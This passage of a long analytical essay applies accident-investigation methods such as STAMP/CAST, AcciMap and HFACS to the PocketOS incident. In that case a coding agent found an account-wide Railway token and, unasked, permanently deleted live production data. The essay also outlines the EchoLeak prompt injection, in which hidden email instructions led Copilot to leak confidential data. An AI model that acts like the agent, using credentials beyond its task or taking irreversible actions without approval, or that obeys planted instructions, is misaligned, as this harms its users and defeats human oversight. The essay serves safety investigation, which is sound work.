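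STAMP has four basic terms for such a situation. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that tries to keep a process within its limits through *control actions*, such as commands, rules and permissions. *Feedback* is the information the controller receives about the state of the process. The *process model* is the controller's picture of the process, which it uses to choose its actions. The operators at Moerdijk pictured a slow, harmless warm-up, and the feedback they received did not correct that picture.

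A controller may make a bad decision even when its model of what it controls is correct. The model may also be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is false, late or missing. The equipment that carries out an action or measures the result may be faulty too, so STAMP still covers ordinary equipment failures. Managers and regulators also count as controllers. Leveson gives each of them a responsibility, the authority to carry it out (the control actions available to them) and accountability, which depends partly on feedback.

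### The five parts of CAST

Leveson published a handbook for CAST in 2019. joelparkerhenderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarises its five parts:

1. **Assemble the basic information.** The investigator draws the boundary of the system and describes the loss, the *hazard* (the state of the system that made the loss possible) and the constraints that would have prevented it. Then come a plain account of the events, a review of the equipment and safeguards, and a list of questions to answer later.
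2. **Model the control structure.** This is a map of who could direct or constrain whom, and what feedback came back.
3. **Examine each component.** The investigator works out what each controller contributed to the loss, what picture it had, and what in its situation explains its behaviour.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, weak systems for storing and sharing safety information, culture, economic pressure and changes over time.
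5. **Write recommendations.** Somebody has to be responsible for each one, and there has to be feedback to check whether it worked.

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a format for examining each component. The investigator records the component's safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the contextual reasons for them, and the flaws in its process model.

The investigator assumes throughout that people's actions made sense to them at the time. The phrases "should have", "could have" and "if only" are warning signs of hindsight bias. The PocketOS agent used one of them in its so-called confession, writing that it "should have asked you first".

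### The control structure around PocketOS

Nobody outside the four companies could complete a CAST investigation of the PocketOS deletion. CAST depends on asking people why they acted as they did, and only Crane and Railway have explained their actions in any detail. Their accounts are enough for a partial analysis.

The loss was that rental firms did not have their bookings on a busy Saturday, and three months of records were missing until Railway recovered them. The hazard was that a program could permanently delete live data without the agreement of anyone responsible for it. Two constraints follow. A program must not delete live data unless somebody entitled to agree has done so, and if a deletion happens anyway, the owner must be able to reverse it before customers need the data.

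Neither Crane nor Railway has identified a part that broke in the ordinary sense. The token worked, the scaffolding ran the command the model requested, and the API carried out a valid request. Cursor's guardrails may be an exception if they were on and Cursor had built them to catch this kind of command.

In the table, each arrow runs from a controller to what it controls. The labels are those used in the AcciMap.

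| Link | Control actions available | Feedback to the controller | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic → agent | Training the model, setting terms of use, cutting off access | The text of requests and replies, for as long as Anthropic keeps them | Any signal that a command had destroyed live data (inferred) |
| Cursor → agent | System prompt, choice of tools, blocked commands, approval prompts | Tool calls and their results | Information about what the token permitted and whether the volume was live (inferred) |
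| PocketOS → agent | The task, project rules, files within reach, approving or stopping a command | Whatever Cursor displayed | Possibly a chance to refuse the command. No record is public |
| PocketOS → its Railway account | Creating tokens, arranging backups, changing settings | Railway's website and documentation | A warning about the token's power (documented) |
| Agent → volume | Commands to Railway's API | The API's replies | A request for confirmation (documented) |
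| Railway → volume | Accepting, delaying or refusing a request | The request, its token and its time | A reliable sign that an agent had sent the request without its owner's agreement (inferred) |

The agent was both a controlled process and a controller in the control structure, since three companies controlled it and it controlled the volume. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems in general can hold both roles at once.

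Three companies controlled the agent, and each could assume that another had dealt with the hazard. PocketOS could rely on Cursor's guardrails, Cursor on the model's training and the customer's approval settings, and Anthropic on the products that its customers build around the model. Leveson lists diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where one company ran the site. Such diffusion is probably harder to avoid among four companies with no common management. However, the public record does not show that anyone at Anthropic or Cursor reasoned this way.

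### Why each controller acted as it did

| Controller | Safety responsibility | Unsafe or missing control action | Flaw in its picture | Why the behaviour made sense then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Finish the staging task without harming live data (inferred) | Deleted a volume without asking (documented) | Treated the deletion as limited to staging (inferred from its later reply) | The task was in staging, a credential mismatch blocked it, and a token was within reach (inferred) |
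| PocketOS | Keep dangerous credentials away from the agent and a recent backup out of its reach (inferred) | Left the token in a readable file and had no recent backup that it could restore by itself (documented) | Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes (documented) | He had made it to manage domains, and the creation page did not make its power obvious (documented) |
| Cursor | Stop destructive commands, as its documentation advertised (documented) | Ran the command (documented). Whether it asked anybody first is unknown | May have treated the command as an ordinary web request (inferred) | Developers send web requests constantly, and a prompt for each would slow them down (inferred) |
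| Anthropic | Train the model to ask before irreversible steps (inferred) | Supplied a model that did not reliably do so (inferred) | May not have foreseen a found token with such wide powers (inferred) | A model that asks about every step is less useful, and Anthropic cannot inspect each customer's tokens (inferred) |
| Railway | Protect customers from accidental deletion (inferred from its own undo feature) | Deleted the volume at once, with no undo (documented) | Treated a valid API request as a deliberate one (inferred) | Customers' scripts relied on immediate execution (documented) |

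The agent's row depends most on unpublished evidence. A human operator's understanding of a plant is in the operator's head, whereas an agent's is largely the text that the scaffolding assembled for that step, along with what the model learned in training. With the trace, an investigator could check whether that text showed that the volume held live data. If it did, the agent disregarded a warning; if not, the agent acted without the information it needed, and the investigator would ask which company could have supplied it.

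There is better evidence that PocketOS misunderstood what the token could do. Crane wrote that he would never have stored it had he known. He has an interest in saying so, but Railway admitted that the token creation page did not make the right choice obvious, which supports his account.

Cursor's position depends on how much its software could have recognised. The command to Railway contained the word `volumeDelete`, so a simple filter could have flagged it as destructive. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters, so the software would have needed information from PocketOS or Railway to tell a live volume from a test one. Without that information, a filter could still have paused every deletion, but it would have interrupted harmless ones too.

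Railway's staff seem to have understood their own product differently. Before the incident, Abdelwahab announced on the company's blog that the 48-hour grace period for deleted projects now covered volumes. He blamed accidental deletions on the tools, not on their users' skill. Yet the Railway employee in the support thread about the 13 April loss knew that API deletions were final. Railway's chief executive, Cooper, told Crane that the event "shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves.

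If Cooper meant the deletion itself, he did not know what his support staff were telling customers. He may instead have been thinking of the lost backups, or of tests on Railway's own tools for agents, which PocketOS's agent never used. A CAST investigator would ask him which he meant, since the answer affects the recommendation. If the chief executive misunderstood the API, Railway needs a better way to pass information from support to management, as well as a longer undo period.

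The customer in that earlier thread wrote that they had deleted the wrong volume, the one with their production data. A person had apparently already run into the same hazard, which is strong evidence against attributing the PocketOS loss to the model alone. It does not show, however, that a person in the agent's position would have searched for a token.

### Feedback that did not cross company lines

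Information that could have prevented the deletion was probably present in the system. Railway's servers presumably held a record of which environment the volume belonged to, but no known channel carried that information to Cursor's scaffolding, which was about to run the command. Nothing in the API's design made the agent fetch it before a deletion.

Railway also lacked information that PocketOS had. PocketOS knew that the agent's task concerned staging, but the API request contained only a token and a command, so Railway's server could not detect that the target didn't match the task. Labeling the request as coming from an agent would have helped only a little, because Railway would also have needed to know what the agent was allowed to do.

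After the deletion, Crane could not find a quick way to reach someone who could restore the data. This problem had little to do with AI, since an emergency contact with the authority to start a recovery would have been just as useful if a customer's own employee had deleted the volume.

Less is known about feedback to the integrator and the model provider. Cursor could receive warnings through its own forum, where users had reported some of the earlier cases that Crane listed. It is not known whether such reports led Cursor to change its approval settings. The conversation about the deletion probably passed through Anthropic's systems when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, but neither company has said whether anything would have alerted an Anthropic employee to it.

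The lack of a common authority becomes a practical problem when a CAST investigation reaches its final step, making recommendations. Railway could and did extend the undo period to its API. Crane wanted more, starting with a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself before any destructive operation. Of his examples, approval by text message or email could meet that standard if the agent has no access to the messages, but typing the volume's name would not, because an agent can usually look it up.

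A confirmation step would also disrupt automated scripts that rely on immediate deletion, whereas an undo period would not affect most of them. The undo period only helps if someone notices the loss within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed in minutes, but a company that rarely uses a volume might notice too late. Someone would have to check how often customers recover their data this way, which Railway can do for its own customers. No one can make Anthropic, Cursor and Railway agree on which of them should detect an unauthorised deletion first.

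### STAMP on AI systems

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, worked through all five parts of CAST for an AI incident. They first examined 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database and grouped them into 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard, none of them unique to AI. They then applied CAST to a program that health systems used to decide which patients should receive extra care. Its model gave each patient a risk score, and patients above the 97th percentile entered the care program automatically, while doctors evaluated those above the 55th.

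The developers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so the model gave them scores that were too low, and Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. As in Leveson's account of Moerdijk, nothing had broken, and the model did what its developers had trained it to do.

Walsh and Schulker found that administrators, doctors and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model performed in use. They recommended using a different measure of need, including outside experts in the design process, and publishing anonymised results. They also considered giving doctors more control over the decision, but noted that this would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias. Approval prompts for AI agents have the same limitation, since they protect nobody if the person approving shares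 the agent's mistaken understanding of the situation.

Walsh and Schulker's case did not involve an agent. The model produced one score per patient and could not search for credentials or send commands to other companies, so the case is a smaller problem than an agent incident. It is still the closest published example discussed here, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published a full CAST investigation of an incident involving an AI agent.

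Other researchers have used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method also based on STAMP that looks for possible accidents before they happen. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company and found technical, human and organisational causes that an unstructured review might miss. An STPA analyst takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For Cursor's approval prompt, they would be:

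- The scaffolding does not ask for approval before a destructive command.
- The scaffolding asks, but the prompt leads the person to approve a command they have not understood.
- The prompt appears after the command has already run.
- One approval stays valid for too long and covers later commands that the person never saw.

The analyst then looks for the circumstances that could produce each of these. For PocketOS, none of the four can be ruled out, because Cursor's approval log is not public.

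Mylius argues that a company with a finished STPA could begin a CAST investigation quickly after a serious incident. Both methods use the same kind of control structure, so investigators would not have to draw a new one, and the list of unsafe control actions would help them find what to stop first. The argument is plausible, but Mylius does not measure the time saved. The benefit also depends on how much the control structure covers. If Cursor drew one for its own product, it might show Railway only as "outside service", and investigators would still have to discover what the token could do and that there was no undo period. A developer can also make the diagram outdated in a minute by saving a new token to a file.

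An investigator can also check whether an old STPA's scenarios included the accident. If they didn't, either the analysts overlooked it or the system has changed since. If they did, the investigator can ask why nobody had put an effective control in place. This comparison, which joelparkerhenderson's summary includes, could reveal more about a company's safety work than the diagram itself.

Barrett and colleagues' December 2025 study uses STPA to describe how people can lose control of a system that contains AI. They go through each part of a control loop, from how the controller decides to its sensors and delays, and provide prompts about what AI could change there. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. The framework covers a simple kind of control loop during operation. They say it does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems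 without a single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. PocketOS had only one AI agent, as far as anybody knows, but it had no single controller, and a person may have shared control with the agent. Barrett and colleagues have therefore left for later the part of the problem that matters most for an incident among four companies.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that STAMP takes too much work. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA. They found defects whose early correction would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. The method therefore seems practical for a large company that analyses its own service. The trial is weaker evidence that it would be practical for a firm the size of PocketOS, which would have to collect information from three suppliers. Mylius also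 accepts that the results depend on expert judgement, but argues that this may be the best available approach where there is little data on rare, severe harms. Two teams might still reach different findings.

A completed analysis can also give false comfort. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, consider STAMP promising for AI but warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analysts chose, and that adding detail within that frame increases the risk that people will mistake a system that passes the analysis for a safe one. Other methods carry the same risk. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where a qualified team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team generated 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

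For PocketOS, the companies' uneven disclosure could distort a CAST analysis, as it does the AcciMap. Kroll and colleagues respond to such problems by arguing that documents help only when they are part of an organisation's regular work and involve people with the authority to act on them. The last part of CAST requires follow-up for the same reason. A test outside the analysis would be better still, and Railway could run one by having an ordinary customer's test volume deleted through the API and timing how long the customer takes to recover it without special help.

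Another dispute concerns the recommendations themselves. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, argued that added safeguards can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Leveson replied, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better because it can reduce both risk and complexity. This is a reason to prefer reversible deletion to a long series of approval prompts, since each prompt adds a decision that people can get wrong, and an undo period limits the harm from a wrong decision.

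The hardest objection to using CAST on agents is that the controller's behaviour varies. Given the same instructions and files, a model may ask a question on one run and delete a volume on the next. Leveson's account of software assumes that a program does what its developers intended, which fits Railway's API well but fits Claude Opus 4.6 badly, because a model learns its behaviour in training without anyone at Anthropic having to write a rule for each action. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP's tools need changes for systems whose developers specify them through examples rather than procedures.

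A defender of STAMP can reply that people's behavior varies too, and STAMP has always included people. An engineer doesn't have to predict when an operator will press the wrong button to see that nothing would stop the consequences. Likewise, it is enough to know that an agent *could* send `volumeDelete` and that the API would execute it with this token.

That is a good reply when the aim is prevention, but it does less to explain the agent's own part. Investigators can ask a human operator what they saw and expected and check the answer against the displays, but they cannot rely on an agent's answer in the same way. They can still use the agent's trace to learn what information it had, and they can run it many times from the same point to see how often it chooses to delete. If it did so in nearly every run, they would have good reason to look for a stable cause in the model, the prompt or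 the files. If it did so once in a thousand runs, they might never find out why it happened in the incident, and it would be much easier to establish the missing limit on the token or the deletion as a cause.

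## Root causes, and how far analysts agree on them

An investigator who can't explain the agent's choice can still call the token, or the instant deletion, the *root cause*. But every cause has causes of its own, and the facts don't establish a deepest one from which everything else followed. The token, for example, was in the file because Crane had stored it there. He stored it because he thought it was harmless, partly because of the page on which he had created it. Somebody at Railway had designed that page, for reasons nobody has published.

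### Stopping rules

*Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no causal predecessor "under the application of the stopping rule". A necessary causal factor is, roughly, something without which the event would not have happened. A *stopping rule* is a reasoned and explicit way to decide when such a factor counts as a root cause. Two analysts who have the same facts but use different stopping rules can therefore name different root causes without either making a mistake.

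In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen (1991) argued that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic stopping rule, and that this has ethical and legal implications. With four companies involved, where the analyst stops may well determine which company's name appears in the finding.

Whether a factor was necessary for an incident is, on its own, a poor guide to where to stop tracing causes. Ladkin imagines a cyclist who sees smoke near his house, rushes off and rides over some nails. Without the smoke he would have watched the road, yet it would be odd to call the smoke a cause of the puncture. The credential mismatch at PocketOS is similar. Without it the agent would have had no apparent reason to look for a token, but a company that removed every mismatch would be no safer when an agent ran into some other obstacle.

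Causes also branch. The deletion needed a request from the model, scaffolding that ran it, a token, and a server that accepted the token, and these trace back to different companies. Applying a stopping rule to every branch would produce several root causes. An analyst who wants only one must also rank them, and Ladkin's definitions require that ranking to be explicit too.

Peerally and colleagues (2016), writing about healthcare, object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that there is one cause, or a handful. They add that investigations too often end in a simple linear story. The IEC's international standard, *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), keeps the name but applies it to any systematic process that identifies the *factors* behind an event. It also says that its techniques are not designed to assign responsibility or liability.

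### Four root causes for one deletion

| Where the analyst stops | "Root cause" | Remedy | What could still happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Train the model to check before irreversible steps, or give it stricter rules | A person or a script deletes the wrong volume |
| The token | A token with access to the whole account lay in a readable file | Keep such tokens off the disk and offer narrower ones | A program that needs a powerful token makes the same mistake |
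| The API | Deletion was immediate, with no way for the customer to undo it | Delay deletions, or require a person to confirm them | An agent misuses the token in a way that no delay can reverse, such as copying private data |
| The product decision | Railway kept an API made for engineers' scripts while more customers arrived through agents | Review every operation that agents can reach before encouraging their use | The review misses an operation, or another cloud host never carries one out |

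The product decision has the weakest support. Crane argues that Railway marketed its server for AI agents too early, but this doesn't explain the incident because his agent never used that server. Leaving the API unchanged did contribute, and Abdelwahab concedes that the assumptions behind it are "getting stretched". But nobody outside Railway knows whether anyone there considered changing the API before April, so calling this a "decision" may overstate it.

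Cursor is missing from the table because little is public about what its scaffolding did. The omission results from stopping where the evidence ends, a rule many investigators probably follow without writing it down. This rule tends to favour whichever company has disclosed least.

The two published accounts also differ in how far they trace the causes. Crane traced the token back to Railway's token-creation page. His five minimum requirements are all changes for vendors to make, although he separately advises Railway's customers to audit their tokens and backups. Abdelwahab attributed the token's excessive access to Railway's design. He attributed the deletion itself to general agent behaviour, saying that agents work from an interpretation of the task that can drift and often don't grasp the difference between staging and production. He did not examine what Anthropic's training or Cursor's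 prompt contributed to that behaviour.

An official investigation can report causes at several clearly separated levels without having to choose between them. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) summarises an investigation by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch into a fatal derailment at Grayrigg in 2007. Parts that held a set of movable rails in position had failed, and a manager who had volunteered to inspect the track forgot to check them. The investigators also found that restricted track access and a staff shortage had led him to combine two inspections. They then listed "underlying" factors, including the rail company's incomplete understanding of how to maintain such equipment.

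### Finding what the method looks for

The method analysts use partly determines where they stop looking for causes, because it directs their attention before they begin. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals, found that each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen and that the causes investigators found reflected that model. Those causes then typically became the problems to fix. A bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers adds that users rarely recognise the model behind their method.

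The two analyses of PocketOS above show the same effect. The AcciMap has a row for law and regulation, which led to an entry on the lack of any rule on undo periods. In CAST, the analyst examines what feedback each controller received, which revealed the missing channel between Railway's records and Cursor's scaffolding. Both findings are correct, but an analyst using only one method could easily have missed the other finding.

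Analysts may put little in the rows for management and government even when a method includes them. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of 73 studies, found more contributing factors at the lower levels of systems, among equipment, staff and operating processes, than at the higher levels. Most of the causes may be at the lower levels, or evidence may just be easier to get there. In the PocketOS case, the exact text of the agent's command is public, but no management meeting minutes from any of the four companies are.

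### Do two analysts reach the same findings?

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) had separate analysts examine the deaths of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. One used AcciMap, one STAMP and one HFACS, which sorts human and organisational failures into fixed categories. The results differed significantly, but because each method had its own analyst, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Salmon and colleagues recommended AcciMap with an added list of typical failures for the industry concerned.

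*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) partly separates differences between analysts from differences between methods. It compares the causal factors in four existing analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. The overlap was 65% between the STAMP studies, 38% between the AcciMap studies, and as little as 8% between studies that used different methods.

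These figures rest on one pair of studies for each method, so a single unusual analyst could account for much of the difference. They also depend on how the researchers decided that two differently worded factors were the same. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier version of the comparison, gave 61% and 31%. The 8% probably overstates the disagreement about what happened, because an AcciMap mostly lists events and decisions while STAMP lists failures of control, and the same fact can look quite different in each.

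The STAMP studies also produced a wider range of recommendations, across several levels, while recommendations from the AcciMap studies concentrated on the system as a whole. In the 2017 version, the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge too.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested the validity of three methods by checking whether trained practitioners' analyses matched an analysis by experts. One of the three was AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of the tasks people and machines perform. All three achieved only moderate agreement with the experts, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. Because experts can also be wrong, agreement with them doesn't show that an analysis is correct.

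*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), from the same research programme, reports the largest test. Thirty practitioners, most with little experience of these methods, attended a training day, practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, and then spent an hour applying each method to the Uber crash in Tempe. Four weeks later they repeated the analyses. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and also compared the results of ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

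Participants first assigned the factors they were given to a level (AcciMap), a control or feedback link (STAMP-CAST) or a task (AcciNet). They then drew links between the factors in AcciMap, or classified the factors in the other two methods. The *hit rate* is the share of one analysis's choices that also appear in the other analysis, and the researchers considered a rate above 80% acceptable.

| Comparison | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
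| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Different people (median) | 42% | 57% | 42% |
| Different people, first step only | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| Different people, second step only | 27% | 56% | 44% |

The 27% is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on an AcciMap, because the links turn a list of factors into an explanation. Typically, only about a quarter of the links in one person's map also appeared in another's. People did not reproduce their own links reliably either, with an average hit rate of 36% after four weeks. The study also cites healthcare work by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams analysing the same case drew 15, 31 and 21 links.

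Analysts agreed with each other more when they used STAMP-CAST, but their task was also easier. They received 17 factors and a finished control structure, while AcciMap users received 37 factors and could connect any of them. The researchers think the ready-made structure might explain part of the advantage, and they accept that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own. When analysts repeated their own analysis, the three methods were about equally consistent.

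### What this means for incidents with AI agents

None of these tests used an incident with an AI agent. The Tempe crash comes closest, but Uber alone made most of the relevant decisions. No one can apply the 42% or 57% figure to PocketOS.

Analysts might agree less about PocketOS than the workshop participants did, because the researchers gave the participants a list of factors. An investigator of an agent incident has to find the factors first, perhaps with logs from one company and no comment from another, and then work out the control structure. Being given the control structure for Tempe was a large part of why participants could manage STAMP-CAST in an hour.

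Professional investigators, however, have more than an hour, usually work in teams and can go back for more evidence. A complete trace would also show much of the order of events, which analysts of older accidents had to infer. It would help less in establishing causal links, since the trace of a single run can't show whether a better rule would have stopped the agent.

Some of the measured disagreement may not matter in practice. Two analysts can put the same factor on neighbouring levels, or draw different arrows from it, and still recommend the same fix. High agreement can also be misleading, because a program that recorded "AI" as the cause of every incident would be perfectly consistent but useless.

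### Practice when the methods are unreliable

The most direct response is to have a second analyst examine the evidence independently, without seeing the first analyst's list of factors and preferably using a different method. Merging their findings would be a mistake. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false findings along with true ones. The disagreements are more useful for showing where more evidence is needed. For example, if one analyst of the PocketOS incident blamed the token's scope and the other did not, investigators could test whether a project token permits `volumeDelete`.

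Analysts should write down their stopping rule before the analysis starts. For an incident involving several companies, a reasonable rule would be to trace every branch back to a choice that someone at the company concerned could have made differently, and to mark any branch where the evidence ran out first. Cursor's branch would then end with "no answer from the company" instead of being left out.

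It also helps to grade each factor twice, once for whether it existed and once for whether it contributed. The two grades can be far apart, as these examples from PocketOS show:

| Factor | Confidence that it existed | Confidence that it contributed | Evidence that could change the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API deletions had no undo period | High, since both sides agree | High for the missing bookings, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes | Proof that he could not have used an undo option in time |
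| The token covered the whole account | High | Medium, because a narrower one might have allowed the same command | A test with a project token |
| The agent took the deletion to be limited to staging | Low, since the only source is its later reply | Medium, if it existed | The trace, and repeated runs from the same point |
| Cursor did not ask for approval | Unknown | Unknown, because a person might have approved | Cursor's approval log |

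Remedies need to be assessed separately from causes. In civil aviation, according to Ladkin, investigators must make recommendations about any hazard they find, even one unrelated to the accident's causes. A customer who can lose both data and backups with one command is in danger, for instance, whether or not PocketOS's own backups survived. Crane's demand for published recovery times also makes sense regardless of how the agent came to send its command.

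The same reasoning favours the undo period. It would have limited the damage whichever of the four root causes an analyst preferred, and it would help a person who deleted the wrong volume just as much. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, which is useful even if nobody ever establishes what happened to Crane's backups.

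## What counts as an error by the agent

Many headlines about PocketOS traced the incident only as far as the agent, as does one of the four root causes above. Aviation investigators were similarly tempted to stop at the pilot, and they have a standard method for finding further causes.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), published by Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann in 2000, sorts the causes of an accident into four tiers. The bottom tier is *unsafe acts*, which are either errors, such as a fumbled routine or a poor decision, or violations, in which somebody knowingly breaks a rule. The next tier up is *preconditions*, such as bad weather or a tired crew. Above that is *unsafe supervision*, such as a manager planning a flight that the crew isn't fit to make. The top tier is *organisational influences*, such as budgets and procedures. The investigator starts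 from the unsafe act and looks for causes in each tier above it.

At PocketOS, the deletion would be the unsafe act, with the credential mismatch and the exposed token as preconditions. The upper tiers fit less well, because a pilot's supervisors normally work for one organisation, whereas no single company supervised this agent. It is also hard to say whether the agent committed an error or a violation. It later quoted rules it had broken, but that doesn't show the rules influenced its decision to delete.

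### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of analysis to agents. It divides causes into *system factors*, which come from how companies developed the agent and stay the same wherever it works; *contextual factors*, which come from the particular task and surroundings; and *cognitive errors*, which are flaws in how the agent carried out the task.

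They note that different parties can act on different causes, but they don't assign causes to companies. The last column of the table below does this using the four roles.

| Cause | What can go wrong | Who can usually change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System: training data and feedback | Poisoned, false or missing data; ratings that reward agreeable answers over correct ones | Model provider |
| System: learning methods | Training reinforces the wrong goal, or the model loses something it had learned | Model provider |
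| System: system prompt | Vague instructions, or instructions that encourage unwanted behaviour | Integrator |
| System: scaffolding | Code that lets malicious text through or hides error messages from the model | Integrator |
| Context: task | Unclear or conflicting instructions; too little time or budget | Deployer |
| Context: tools | Tools that are unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task needs | Tool supplier for what a tool does, integrator for which tools the product includes, deployer for credentials |
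| Context: information | Missing, outdated or false information; text planted by an attacker | Deployer for its own files; often none of the four for the open web |
| Cognitive: observation | The agent overlooks relevant input or attends to irrelevant input | Nobody directly |
| Cognitive: understanding | It draws a conclusion from too little information or a wrong assumption | Nobody directly |
| Cognitive: decision-making | It puts the wrong goal first or considers too few alternatives | Nobody directly |
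| Cognitive: action execution | It sends a malformed request or ignores an error message | Nobody directly |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to describe visible flaws in an agent's output, and they stress that the term does not imply a humanlike mind. They place these errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the system and its context, so companies can reduce them only by changing factors in the upper rows.

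Their example is a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or fail to see that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

Even the company responsible can have difficulty identifying system factors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

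PocketOS's agent made at least two cognitive errors, if its later reply is accurate. It concluded from too little information that the deletion would affect only staging, and it either did not consider asking Crane or chose not to. It made no error of execution, since the command was well formed and had its normal effect. The trace would show whether the agent also overlooked information in its input, which would be an error of observation, or never received that information, which would belong under context.

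The framework does not handle the token well. In their main text, Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a problem, chiefly because an attacker could exploit it. Their appendix, which is supposed to be the fuller list, omits it. An investigator using the appendix as a checklist could go through every entry on tools without being prompted to ask what the token permitted. Neither list has an entry for a tool whose effects the customer cannot undo.

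### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the model behind Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so EchoLeak was a near miss unless somebody had already exploited it.

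From public information, they identify causes in all three groups:

- The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious text, and did not stop confidential data from reaching an outsider.
- The attacker's request was in an inbox that Copilot could read. Little is public about which wordings would have worked.
- The model either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

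The two possibilities in the last item call for different repairs. If the model could not tell the commands apart, Microsoft might need to separate untrusted text more clearly from the user's request. If it could, the problem would more likely be in the model's training. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of what the patch changed.

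The case also shows how easily an analysis can omit a company. Ezell and colleagues discuss Microsoft's scaffolding and its patch, but they refer to the model only as Copilot's "underlying large language model" and don't say who trained it.

### What the framework leaves out

HFACS has two tiers for supervisors and organisations, and the Ezell framework has no equivalent of either. Ezell and colleagues describe incidents as chains that run from organisational practices to individual errors, but the most distant causes on their list are design and training choices. An investigator can record that a system prompt was vague, for example, but has no category for the deadline that cut short the prompt's review or the manager who approved it.

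Ezell and colleagues' framework treats regulators as people who receive reports and can demand better analysis, but never as contributors to an incident. The NTSB's finding about Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing would not fit any of its categories. It also has no category for a person who approves a dangerous command without reading it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, but the gaps they mention concern particular industries and future developments. The framework is probably most useful as a checklist for the bottom rows of an AcciMap, and investigators would need another source of questions for the rows above.

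### The decisive step

Computer scientists have mostly studied the narrower question of where in a run the agent went wrong. They usually point to the *decisive step*, the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, express this idea as a formula. Let σ be the trace of a run, and let f(σ) be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g(σ, i) be the run with step i corrected. Step i caused the failure if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, specify that everything before step i stays the same while later steps adjust to the correction, and that if several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

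At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token, used the one it found and sent the deletion command. Correcting any of these steps would have saved the data, so the search, which came first, is probably the decisive one. Crane's decision to leave the token in a file and Railway's lack of an undo period can't be decisive, because neither is a step in the trace. An investigator who looks only for the decisive step can therefore only find something the agent did. Wang and colleagues similarly object that the definition ignores what happens before and after the run, including the prompt.

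*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake, the decisive step is its failure to do so. At PocketOS, the decisive step could then move from the agent's search to the failure of a Cursor safeguard, if one was on and should have stopped the command. One could even argue that the loss of bookings was not inevitable until Saturday morning, because Railway had a copy of the data all along.

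### Can software find the step?

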